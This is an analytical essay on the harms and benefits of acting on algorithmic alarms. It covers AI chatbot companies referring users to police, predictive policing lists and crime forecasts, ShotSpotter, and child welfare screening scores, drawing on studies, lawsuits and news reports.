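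Reporting her was probably right, because she named a target and claimed to have a weapon, and a quick visit could establish whether the gun existed. She was charged with a felony, but Florida law makes the written threat itself a crime, so prosecutors don't need to prove that she planned an attack. A conviction would show that she wrote the messages, which Anthropic already knew. Counting arrests or convictions as true alarms therefore exaggerates how many of the people reported were dangerous.

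A false alarm can be hard to recognise even afterwards. On 3 April 2026, after an alert from the FBI, an elite French police unit arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Officers found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions, according to Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg*. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and doctors hospitalised him against his will when he left custody. A company's records might list him as a man in crisis who received treatment, but the study of borderline patients in Pittsburgh suggests that the hospital stay itself may have put him in danger.

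### Which figures are missing

These cases became public because they led to arrests, so they can't show what usually happens. OpenAI claims that its 200 or more referrals in the third quarter of 2026 "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and cites two news stories. One is about the Brazilian farmer. The state police already had his case on 16 June, so OpenAI must have reported him in the second quarter.

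As Rijo points out, the company didn't say which countries received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, or whether the total had gone up. To estimate the predictive value, someone would need to know whether the police found evidence of preparation, a threat the user had also made elsewhere, or nothing in each case. If they found evidence in 60 of 200 cases, the predictive value would be about 30%, with a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. A single quarter's referrals are therefore enough for a useful estimate if someone collects the results.

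Estimating H and B requires more information. The company would have to learn whether the police called, visited or arrested the user, whether anyone was hurt, and what happened to the user in the following months. It would also need to know how many of the users it flagged but chose not to report later attacked someone. This number is the hardest to get because a company usually learns of such an attack only when the attacker is named in the news.

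OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. The company promises to include anonymised examples, policy changes, an account of how well its safeguards work, and "relevant data". It hasn't committed to publishing referral counts by country, numbers of bans or any results from the police. Anonymised examples won't substitute for this information if the company picks them.

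Even perfect referrals would prevent only a small share of killings. O'Leary puts ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions. At a homicide rate of one per 100,000 people a year, which is low by world standards, 500 million users would commit about 5,000 killings a year. At the current rate, OpenAI makes around 800 referrals a year. Many killers don't plan, and most presumably never mention a plan to a chatbot.

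### Should the law require companies to report?

After the Tumbler Ridge killings, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would regulate the companies if OpenAI didn't change. Their case is easy to understand, because eight people died, a private company had information that might have helped, and nobody outside the company had any say in its rule for contacting the police.

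But a legal duty to report could have made a difference in June 2025 only if it had set a lower standard than OpenAI's own, which the reviewers had concluded the account didn't meet. The disagreement is therefore about what the action threshold should be and who gets to choose it.

Geist opposes a lower threshold for reporting users to the police. He argues that people could face police investigations over private writing, and that the same logic would extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online, since technology companies handle nearly everything people write. He would first require companies to publish their rules for escalating a case and yearly totals of what they disclose to the police. If those rules proved too strict, the government could write uniform ones. He thinks a company should be judged on whether it followed a sound process, even if reporting the user would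 have been better in hindsight.

Geist's order of events is better, because a legislature that set a threshold today would have to guess at H and B. But it would still have to guess with his yearly totals, because the number of referrals doesn't show how many were true or what the police did about them. The police would have to tell the company or a regulator how each case ended, and a law could require that without causing any more police visits.

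A duty would also cover only companies that can see their users' chats. Wilkins notes that people now have a near-endless choice of chatbots, and some models run on a person's own computer. Someone planning an attack who knows about the duty can easily avoid it, but someone confused or distressed probably won't think to. The people a duty catches may therefore be less dangerous on average than those companies catch now.

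Canada's federal privacy law lets an organisation disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The organisation must then notify the person whose information was disclosed in writing. US law lets providers of communications services make similar disclosures in good faith. These laws permit reporting but don't require it, so the decision is left to the reviewers.

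Courts may set the standard before any legislature does. In March 2026, the family of a girl who was badly wounded at Tumbler Ridge sued OpenAI in British Columbia for not warning the police. Other cases concern what ChatGPT told people. In April, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of killing two people and wounding six at a university there (Ars Technica, *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting*, 2026). Oregon sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety.

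### Does reporting make people stop talking?

Therapists have had a duty of this kind for half a century. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned Poddar, found him rational and let him go. He never went back to therapy, and two months later he killed Tarasoff. Nobody had warned her or her parents. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

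The case is usually cited as an argument for warning people, but it also involved a report to the police that achieved nothing and was followed by the end of the treatment. Therapists objected at the time that patients would stop confiding in them, and that dangerous people would go untreated as a result.

The economist Griffin Edwards tested this in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). Other states had adopted duties to warn at different times and in different forms, and some had none. He compared how homicide rates changed in states that adopted a mandatory duty with how they changed over the same years in states whose rules stayed the same. This removes the effect of fixed differences between states, such as Louisiana always having more murders than Vermont, and of national trends that affect all states equally. He estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by 5%.

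If that is right, the laws caused more deaths than they prevented. Edwards suggests that patients may hide violent thoughts or avoid therapy, and that therapists who fear a lawsuit may avoid violent patients or stop asking about violence.

The size of the effect is difficult to believe, because only some killers would ever have seen a therapist. If people who might have done so commit 10% of homicides, their killings would have to rise by half to raise the total by 5%. Many states also adopted their rules in the 1980s and early 1990s, when the crack trade sent homicide rates up and then down, in different cities at different times. If a state happened to adopt a duty just before its local crime wave, the law would appear to have increased homicides.

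The method has another weakness, which economists understood properly only after Edwards published. When states adopt a law at different times, this kind of comparison partly uses early adopters as a benchmark for late ones. If the law's effect grows over the years, the benchmark changes too, and the estimate can be too high or too low. Someone could rerun the analysis with newer methods that avoid this problem. Until then, the study is a good reason to take the deterrent effect seriously, but not a good basis for estimating its size precisely.

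In the chatbot example, a 5% increase would add half a dangerous user to the original 10, or 25 units of harm. If police visits always work, that is small compared with the 377 units of good that reporting does. If visits work one time in ten, reporting does only 12 units of good, and the extra 25 units of harm outweigh it. Whether reporting helps overall depends far more on how often police visits work than on whether the true increase is 3% or 7%.

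Chatbot users could react to the risk of being reported more or less strongly than therapy patients. A patient who goes silent loses a trained professional's help, and nobody has shown that talking to ChatGPT about violence makes people less violent. But a therapist knows the patient and can judge a threat in person, whereas a chatbot company reports strangers based on text. Many users also don't know that anyone might read their chats, as the woman with the "diary" evidently didn't. More of them will find out with each publicised arrest, so the deterrent effect will probably grow.

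### Who gets blamed for which mistake

When a company fails to report a killer, ministers summon its executives and families sue. Few people have heard of the harmless person hurt by a mistaken report, and he may be too embarrassed to complain and would struggle to prove that he was never dangerous. A company that responds to blame will therefore give failures to report more weight, relative to mistaken reports, than everyone else does.

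Suppose OpenAI bears all of the harm from every miss but only 5% of the harm it does to innocent users. For a police visit that always works, the true action threshold is 2%, since H is 1 and B is 49. The company behaves as if H were 0.05, which gives a threshold of 0.1%. Each raw flag in the chatbot example has a 0.9% chance of being true, which is below 2% but above 0.1%, so the company gains by sending the police to all of the roughly 1,009 people its software flags.

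| Policy | Net good, counting all harm | Net good as the company counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Report every flagged user | −559 units | 391 units |
| Review first, then report | 377 units | 396 units |

When all harm is counted, review turns a disastrous policy into a good one, but by the company's count it adds only 5 units of value. If a needless police visit is valued at $1,000, the company has reason to spend only about $5 on each review, while counting all harm would justify $370. Lopsided blame therefore leads the company to review less carefully as well as to lower its threshold for reporting, and careless review is harder for outsiders to notice than a change in the rules.

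Banks have had this problem for years with reports of suspicious payments. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) showed that heavy fines for failing to report money laundering can lead banks to report so many harmless customers that investigators can no longer find the important cases. Its remedies include smaller fines and a fee that banks pay for each report. The same thing could happen to police who receive referrals from chatbot companies. If they visit 30 harmless people for each dangerous one, they will come to treat the referrals as a nuisance, which will lower B even for the true alarms.

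OpenAI doesn't seem to have reached that point. Around 200 referrals a quarter is tiny for a company of its size, and it has reasons to hold back, since users who fear the police may switch to a competitor. But its criteria have moved towards more reporting, and all the public pressure since February has been in that direction.

Fees would be a poor solution for threats to life, because they might discourage a referral that would save someone. Outside auditors could instead read random samples of the cases a company reported and those it dismissed, along with what the police later found. The company would then have to answer for needless police visits as well as missed attacks. At present it can be hard to establish who made the mistake. It isn't clear who told the FBI about the man in Strasbourg, so he may not know whom to complain to.

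## What did police risk lists and crime forecasts do to the people they flagged?

Police departments acted on software warnings about people and places years before chatbot companies began reporting their users. Some of these programmes ran for most of a decade, so researchers, journalists and courts have had time to examine how the police used the warnings and what happened next.

### Chicago's list of 426 people

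In March 2013, the Chicago Police Department sent its district commanders the names of 426 people it considered at very high risk of gun violence. This was the Strategic Subject List, which officers called the heat list. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the list for the research organisation RAND in *Predictions put into practice*.

The first version of the score used only two numbers. One was how many of the people arrested with a man had later become homicide victims. The other counted homicide victims among people arrested with someone who had been arrested with him. The software counted links from the past five years, gave recent ones more weight and converted the total into a multiple of the average person's risk of being killed. The developers capped this at "500+" because they didn't trust the multiples in the thousands that the formula gave some people.

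The score predicted who would be a victim, but the department treated everyone on the list as a "person of interest" and gave commanders almost no guidance on what to do. Nobody mentioned the list in over two-thirds of the presentations researchers watched at headquarters. Most districts simply told officers to make contact with the people on it. The advice that senior officers did give included finding ways to detain listed people for longer.

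The department refused to choose people for the list at random, so the researchers had to find similar unlisted people another way. Some districts had few high scorers and listed people with lower scores, while staff elsewhere removed high scorers by hand. As a result, many unlisted people had scores like those of listed people. Among 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim, the researchers gave the most weight to those who best matched the listed group in age, race, arrest history, police contacts and score. They then compared what happened to the two groups over the following year.

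People on the list were no more or less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who weren't on it. They were about 50% more likely to have a recorded police stop, and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. Homicides in the city fell after the list came out, but had already been falling for months.

The figure of 2.88 is based on nine arrested people from the list and five from the matched group. The researchers tested five outcomes, and the chance that at least one would look this strong by luck is about 5%. If the effect is real, either the list provoked shootings or it led the police to suspect the people on it. Saunders and her co-authors think the second explanation is more likely, and the department told them that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. They couldn't rule out the first, because the police data gave no shooting date for four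 of the nine people from the list.

Even a perfect response to the list could have done little to reduce killings in Chicago, because only 3 of the 405 people killed there that year were on it. Among the listed people, 0.7% were killed, compared with 0.4% of the 17,754 unlisted people with links to a victim. If being shot or being arrested for a shooting counts as a correct prediction, the list was correct for 29 people, or 6.8%.

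The predictions got better. The developers later reported that 29% of the 400 people they ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months, the same predictive value as in the chatbot example. But the department still hadn't found a useful way to respond to the predictions. The first list didn't distinguish likely shooters from likely victims, who presumably need different things from the police.

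The list also grew far beyond its original purpose. By July 2018, the department had scored 399,412 people, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Everyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, even if a court had acquitted them, while a gunshot victim with no arrests got none. Nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. One commander believed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or their associates, but only 16% were confirmed as members in the department's data.

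Police used the scores to help decide whom to offer social services, but commanders could also use them to select people for tougher prosecution. Those responses should have very different action thresholds, since an unneeded offer of job training does far less harm than an unneeded prison sentence. The department shut the programme down in November 2019.

### Robert McDaniel's visitors

In July 2013, a police commander visited the home of Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with one misdemeanour conviction. Gorner's *Chicago police use 'heat list' to prevent violence* (Chicago Tribune, August 2013) reports that McDaniel was probably on the police "heat list" because he had once been arrested over marijuana with a childhood friend who was later shot dead. The commander warned McDaniel to commit no more crimes, and a criminal justice expert who came with her offered him help. Two officers waited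 on the porch, where the neighbours could see them.

McDaniel told Gorner he was afraid the neighbours would take him for a police informer. In The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021), he says they did. Officers kept turning up at the shop where he worked, and his friends stopped talking to him. A crew making a documentary about predictive policing then filmed him at home, which made people more suspicious. Later, men he knew asked whether he was an informer. A day or two after that, somebody in a passing car shot him in the knee. In August 2020, two gunmen ambushed him in an alley near his home and shot him again.

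The Verge couldn't confirm the first shooting from police records, but a surveillance camera recorded the second. McDaniel's fear is on record from 2013, so he didn't invent it afterwards to explain the shootings. But other things besides the visit also drew attention to him, and he lived in one of the most violent parts of Chicago, so he might have been shot anyway.

The RAND study found no general rise in shootings of listed people, but it can't show much about visits like this one because only one district was making them at the time, to fewer than 5% of the people on the list. Police, social workers and community leaders went on to visit more than 1,300 people over three years, according to New York Times figures quoted in Upturn's *What is the system trying to predict?*. The inspector general found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated the next four versions of the model.

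If McDaniel is right, the police response exposed a harmless man to the danger it was supposed to prevent. Anyone checking the list's accuracy might count his shooting as a correct prediction.

People on the list also came to harm when police did nothing. Gorner describes Jacobi Herring, a 21-year-old on the list who was shot dead that August as he walked home from a party. Four people once arrested with him were also on the list. Police had so far visited people only in McDaniel's district, and Herring lived elsewhere in the city. Nobody knows whether a visit would have saved him.

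### Twelve thousand checks in Pasco County

Unlike Chicago's commanders, who had little idea what to do with their list, sheriff's deputies in Pasco County, Florida, had clear orders. In *Targeted*, a Tampa Bay Times investigation, McGrory and Bedi (2020) found that the sheriff's office had put almost 1,000 people on its lists in five years, at least a tenth of them under 18. Deputies had gone to check on the people listed more than 12,500 times.

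The software gave people points for each arrest, even if prosecutors had dropped the charges, and for being a suspect. A person's score also rose if they appeared in five or more police reports, including as a witness or victim. Every three months, analysts reviewed the highest scorers by hand and chose about 100 "prolific offenders".

Rio Wojtecki, 15, had one set of charges, for stealing motorised bicycles with a friend. He already had a state probation officer, but deputies came to his home at least 21 times in about four months. One night, a few hours after a visit, he struggled to breathe and collapsed. A hospital doctor thought anxiety was the likely cause. The sheriff's office said he was in a gang, which he and his mother denied.

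The targets' relatives suffered too. Deputies fined one target's mother $2,500 for keeping five chickens in her backyard. A former corporal, Royce Rodgers, said his captain had told him to make the visits so aggressive that people would want to move. When Robert Jones wouldn't make his teenage son and a friend come outside, Rodgers recalled, "we arrested the dad". Jones, who eventually left the county, told FOX 13 that deputies had visited hundreds of times in a year (*Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*).

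Many of the visits were polite. Of the 21 families McGrory and Bedi interviewed, two were glad that deputies had intervened with their teenagers. One father was surprised but not bothered.

Property crime in Pasco fell after the programme began in 2011, as the sheriff's office pointed out, but it fell by a similar amount in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, and violent crime rose only in Pasco. The comparison is crude, since the counties may differ in other ways, but it gives no sign that B was large. Driving families out could also have lowered the county's crime figures without preventing any crime, because a boy whose family moved could go on stealing cars in the next county.

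Lawyers for four residents found an email in which a deputy described the programme's goal as getting people "to move away or go to prison". The lawyers worked for the Institute for Justice, which opposes such programmes. The case ended on the eve of trial, according to the institute's *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024). The sheriff admitted that the checks had violated the plaintiffs' rights under three amendments to the Constitution, and promised never to resume the programme. In 2022, his office had said it would "not apologize" for it, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024).

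A risk fund run by the Florida Sheriffs Association paid the $105,000 settlement, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*. That amount works out to about $8 for each recorded check. A settlement that small gives an agency little financial reason to stop doing harm.

### Microphones that listen for gunshots

Software can also flag a place. ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, uses microphones on city streets to detect sounds like gunfire and locate their source. An employee listens to the recording and reports likely gunshots to the police, who send officers.

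Between January 2020 and May 2021, Chicago police responded to 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts, or about 97 a day, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). They recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. Officers documented stopping someone after 2.1% of the alerts.

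SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* objects that finding no evidence doesn't make an alert false, since a gunman may pick up his shell casings and leave before the police arrive. That objection is fair. The company also puts its false alarm rate at 0.5%, citing a firm of analysts. But officers who find an empty street usually can't tell whether they missed a gunman or someone setting off fireworks, so it is hard to see how anyone could establish such a precise figure.

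In deciding whether to send a car, the chance that officers will find someone to help or arrest also matters more than the chance that the gunfire was real. If 99.5% of alerts were real but officers found no such person in 90% of cases, most responses would still achieve nothing. They would also put people nearby at some risk, because officers arrive expecting a gunman, as they did at the school in Baltimore County.

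The company's better argument is that its alerts led police to more than 800 gunshot victims whom nobody had reported to 911, about one for every 60 alerts. Nobody has shown that early help saved one in ten of these victims, but if it did, the system saved about 80 lives in 17 months, which would justify many wasted trips.

Later research found that police responded faster with gunshot detection, but shootings did not fall. Piza's *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*, a study of Chicago and Kansas City, found that police recovered more guns in the areas with sensors, but the system had no effect on the number of people shot or the share of gun crimes solved. Officers took no more enforcement action after alerts than after 911 calls, which is evidence against the worry that alerts cause many extra arrests. Kansas City police were 15% more likely to class alerts than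 911 calls as unfounded, according to the National Institute of Justice's *I Studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City*.

Chicago switched off its ShotSpotter gunshot sensors in September 2024. Response times to the most urgent calls then fell by an average of 4.2 minutes in areas where the sensors had been, according to the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*. SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, cites police data showing that officers reached gun violence about 2.4 minutes faster when only its system had reported it than when only a caller had (*Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*). Both findings can be true, because an alert may get officers to one street corner sooner while delaying their response to calls elsewhere. But the 4.2-minute figure comes from a simple before-and-after comparison, so it may reflect other changes.

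### Forecasting where crime will happen

Other software predicts which blocks will have the most crime so that police can patrol them. Mohler et al. (2015) tested a method based on models of earthquake aftershocks. Each burglary temporarily raises the predicted chance of another one nearby, just as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely.

The software correctly predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a police analyst using the usual maps. In the field trial, patrols that followed the software reduced crime by an estimated average of 7.4%, based on the time officers spent in the marked areas. Patrols that followed the analyst's predictions had no significant effect.

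Developers of the software helped write the study, as Saunders and colleagues point out. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, by Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, reports that in a separate trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, forecasts reduced property crime no more than ordinary maps of crime hot spots did. But the trial was small, and some districts didn't carry out the plan in full, so it could have missed a real effect as large as the one Mohler et al. found.

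The two trials together make a modest benefit plausible. A patrol car on a busy street does much less harm to any one person than 21 visits to a teenager's home, so even a small benefit may be worth having. But if the officers stop and search everyone they see, H rises and the forecast needs to be far better.

### When a response produces the next alarm

Police create records when they respond to an alarm, and those records can trigger the next alarm. In Pasco, deputies entered what they learned on each check into the system. Every visit gave them another chance to suspect or arrest someone, which would add points to that person's score and justify more visits.

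*To Predict and Serve?*, a 2016 article by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, used police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, to test a published algorithm that forecasts where crime will occur. Surveys suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police had recorded most drug crimes in a few poorer neighbourhoods where most residents weren't white. Following the forecasts would have sent officers back to those neighbourhoods, and Black residents would have faced the extra policing at about twice the rate of white residents.

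A small invented example shows how this works. Two neighbourhoods, North and South, have exactly the same amount of drug crime. Past policing has left 60 records in North and 40 in South. The city has ten patrols, and each finds two offences a week wherever it goes. The table shows North's share of all records under three rules:

| Rule | At the start | After 1 week | After 5 weeks | After 20 weeks |
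|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send every patrol to the area with more records | 60% | 67% | 80% | 92% |
| Divide patrols in proportion to records | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Divide patrols in proportion, but correct the new records | 60% | 57% | 53% | 51% |

North and South have the same amount of crime, but when every patrol goes to North, the police never find any in South, and after 20 weeks the data seem to show that North has nearly all of it. The error persists even if the patrols are divided, with six in North finding 12 offences and four in South finding 8. Dividing the number of offences found in each area by its share of the patrols corrects the error, giving 12/0.6 for North and 8/0.4 for South, or the true figure of 20 each.

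Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues worked out the general mathematics of this feedback loop in their 2018 paper, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. If one area has slightly more crime, dividing patrols in proportion to uncorrected records eventually sends nearly all of them there. Residents' crime reports weaken the loop, because people call about a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby, but they don't remove it as long as the software also learns from what patrols discover. Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that works much like the one in the table.

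The strongest contrary evidence comes from Los Angeles. In a 2018 paper on whether predictive policing leads to biased arrests, Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler found that the ethnic mix of people arrested was about the same whether patrols followed the software or an analyst. That suggests the software was no worse than the analyst. However, analysts also work from old crime records, so both could keep sending patrols back to places where police had already recorded crime.

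Alarms about a place can also lead police to suspect a person there. Chicago's inspector general read a sample of 72 reports of police stops that mentioned ShotSpotter but didn't match a specific alert. In ten, officers referred to how often alerts occurred in the area, sometimes as part of their reason for stopping or patting someone down. The sensors covered only 12 police districts, so people elsewhere couldn't come under suspicion this way. If such a stop led to a drug arrest while the Strategic Subject List was in use, the arrest could also have raised the person's score on the list.

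### The same alarm with a job offer

Chicago has also tested a very different response to a high predicted risk of violence. READI Chicago offered men an 18-month job along with cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the thoughts that lead them to act. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (2024), by Monica Bhatt, Sara Heller and colleagues, evaluated the programme. The 2,456 men in the study came through an algorithm's predictions, outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods, or prisons and jails. The offer went to men chosen at random from this group.

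The men were in great danger. Among those not offered the programme, there were 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men over 20 months. About 55% of those offered it took part, a high share for people whom services usually struggle to reach.

The programme didn't significantly change the main measure the researchers had chosen in advance, an index combining three kinds of serious violence. One of the three, arrests for shootings and homicides, fell by 65%, but after a correction for testing several outcomes, a difference that large would still arise by chance about 13% of the time. The estimated savings to society were $182,000 to $916,000 per participant, 4 to 18 times the cost. This result was statistically significant, but it relies heavily on a small number of very costly shootings.

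The men whom outreach workers had referred did much better. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%, and they were victims 43% less often. The researchers had planned to examine this group separately, and both results remained statistically significant after the correction. The benefits were concentrated among the referred men whom the algorithm also rated high-risk. Outreach workers may have been able to tell which of the men in danger were ready to accept help.

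These results don't prove that jobs and therapy work for everyone an algorithm flags, and the main result gives some reason to doubt it. But a supportive response can be worthwhile even if it prevents far fewer shootings than a police visit would have to. Chicago's first list had 426 people, 29 of whom were shot or arrested for a shooting within a year. Suppose each shooting does 50 units of harm. If a police visit does 1 unit of harm to each person visited, the visits have to prevent about 29% of those shootings to offset the harm they do. If an offer of work does only 0.05 units of harm per person, because people can turn it down, the offers have to prevent about 1.5%.

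This leaves out READI's main drawback, its cost. The researchers' figures imply roughly $50,000 per participant. A city that can't afford this for everyone on a list has to choose whom to enroll, and outreach workers' judgment seems worth including in that choice.

The Chicago police also offered help, but they combined it with a threat. In 2013, McDaniel told Gorner that he was considering the offer because he had a young daughter and another child on the way. When one of his original visitors came back in 2020 and offered to help him find work, he refused. "I can't trust them," he told The Verge. A harsh response can therefore reduce the benefit of a later, milder one.

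### What the law restricts

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned software that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban also generally doesn't cover forecasts about places.

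The ban might not have stopped either list. Chicago's first score predicted who would be killed, so the department could have argued that the score didn't predict crimes, even though officers used the list to look for suspects. Pasco's sheriff could have argued that arrest records were verifiable facts and that analysts made the final choice. A court might have rejected both arguments, but the harm in each case came from what the police did with the names.

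The United States has no similar federal ban, and the Pasco case centred on how deputies treated the people flagged. Deputies may knock on someone's door as any visitor may, but the sheriff admitted that the checks had gone beyond that. Challenging police conduct in court addresses the harm directly, whatever the quality of the software, but it is slow. The programme began in 2011, and the residents' lawsuit took more than three years. A Florida appeal court also ruled that the sheriff's office had broken the law by withholding public records about the programme, according to Southern Legal Counsel, which brought that case.

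Britain is expanding its use of crime forecasts. In August 2025, the government announced plans for an interactive map that would, by 2030, predict where crime is likely to happen across England and Wales. Earlier that year, the campaign group Statewatch revealed that the Ministry of Justice was working on a model to predict which people already known to the authorities might kill. The ministry said the work was only for research. Starting with research is sensible, but if the model is ever used, someone will have to decide what happens to the people it flags and test that response as carefully as the predictions.

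## What did child welfare screening scores do to children and families?

A child welfare agency in Colorado agreed to a randomised trial of its risk scores, which researchers couldn't do with Chicago's list. For 17 months from November 2020, the trial randomised whether staff could see a family's risk score before deciding whether to investigate. The score closely resembled Allegheny County's, which has drawn far more study and criticism.

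### What the Allegheny score predicts

Hotline staff in Allegheny County decide more than 80 times a day whether to investigate a family. Pennsylvania law requires them to pass every report of abuse, such as a beating, to an investigator. They may dismiss the other four-fifths of reports, which mostly concern neglect.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates how likely a judge is to remove a child from home within two years if the county investigates. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that the tool draws on earlier reports about the family, court and jail records, use of other county services and the child's birth record. It doesn't use race. The developers, who included Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and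 2014.

Each child in the household gets a score from 1 to 20, but the screener sees only the highest. If that score is 18 or more and any child is under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk" warning instead of a number. The software then selects an investigation by default, and only a supervisor can cancel it. Supervisors cancelled about a quarter of these defaults in the tool's early days, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. By 2024, the county also had a default that recommended dismissal if the score was 12 or less and every child was at least seven.

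The score predicts whether a child will be removed from home, though the county's website describes it as estimating the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm". Removal usually requires an investigation first, so the county's past decisions shape its future scores, much as past patrols shape crime forecasts.

### What screeners did with the score

During the tool's first year, a software fault showed some screeners the wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the mistake as an experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They worked out what each score should have been and found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which nobody had seen, more closely than the wrong ones. Screeners resisted wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

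This is good evidence that screeners didn't obey the software blindly. They had heard the caller's account and could read the same county records, so they could form a view of the family without the score. But having their own view protects only against faults in the software. If the records contain a malicious report from an ex-husband, it may distort the score and the screener's judgment in the same way.

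Screeners also had trouble understanding the tool. According to interviews described in the county's summary, they didn't know what data it used, and some reran it with slightly different entries to work out how it behaved. Some felt pressure to follow its recommendations.

Wildeman (2026) examines transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* and reports that the caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention only to very high or very low ones. Even then, they rarely changed their decisions to match. When they disagreed with a score, they said the software relied too much on the past and did not account for context.

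### Did Allegheny's decisions improve?

The county hired two Stanford researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, to find out. Their *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) counted an investigation as accurate if the county then took further action, and a dismissal as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Both measures depend on what other people do after the decision. A child may go unreported because they are safe, or because they have stopped going to school, where a teacher would have noticed bruises.

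Their second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), compared about 31,000 children reported before the county had any tool with about 20,000 reported after it adopted a later version. The share of neglect reports that led to an investigation rose by about 2 percentage points, almost entirely among families with the highest scores. Removals within six months of an investigation fell by 2.7 points.

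Abuse reports are a useful comparison because the score isn't used to decide whether to investigate them. Removals after those reports also fell, by 1.5 points. That leaves about 1.2 points of the drop in neglect removals that the tool and the new rules introduced with it could explain, though the pandemic, which began partway through the later period, may also have affected the results. The share of investigated neglect cases in which the county provided services fell by 8 points. Better targeting should have raised that share, although it fell for abuse reports too. These results are compatible with a modest benefit or with none.

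### Was the score fair to Black families?

In 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that the tool led to more investigations of Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents, according to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents. One reason to expect such differences is that the county has the most data on people who use its services. A family that pays for private treatment leaves fewer records than one that relies on a public clinic.

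Showing only the highest score in a household also makes large families more likely to trigger the high-risk rule. If each child had an independent 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, a family with one child would trigger the rule 15% of the time and a family with five would trigger it 56% of the time. The real difference is smaller because siblings share much of their history. But reports about Black children in the county tend to involve more children, so the rule probably affects Black children more.

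Two studies of racial gaps in the county seem to contradict each other. In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues compared four years of screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the scores alone. The scores alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, which screeners reduced to 9 points. Rittenhouse and her co-authors instead compared decisions before and after the county adopted the tool, and found that it reduced an 11-point gap by about 3 points, mostly among families with high scores.

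Both can be right, because the first study compares screeners who have the score with the score alone, while the second compares them with screeners who don't have it. The gap was about 11 points for screeners without the score, 8 or 9 for screeners with it, and 20 for the score alone. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the two studies used different methods, but they suggest the same tool could reduce unfairness in one office and increase it in another that acts on scores automatically.

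A smaller gap isn't necessarily better for children, because it could mean that the county misses more Black children in danger or investigates more white families needlessly. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that both kinds of mistake became less common for both groups. But they identified mistakes by looking at later removals, and the county is unlikely to remove a child from a family it never investigates, so they could have missed children who were in danger in those families.

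### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) avoided much of this problem. The trial covered 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties, where teams of about five social workers met every weekday morning to discuss new reports. The teams heard the caller's account, looked up the family's history and agreed on whether to send an investigator. They sent one in about 30% of cases.

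A computer randomly assigned each household to one of two groups. The team could see the children's scores for one group and worked as usual, without scores, for the other. A family stayed in its group if someone reported it again during the trial.

The score estimated the chance that a child would be removed to foster care within two years, from under 0.5% for a score of 1 to 48% for a score of 20. It didn't account for the new allegation, because the state's computers didn't hold its text. The social workers knew this and could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

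Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records. They included six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, starting 30 days after the report so that treatment arranged by an investigator wouldn't be counted as new harm.

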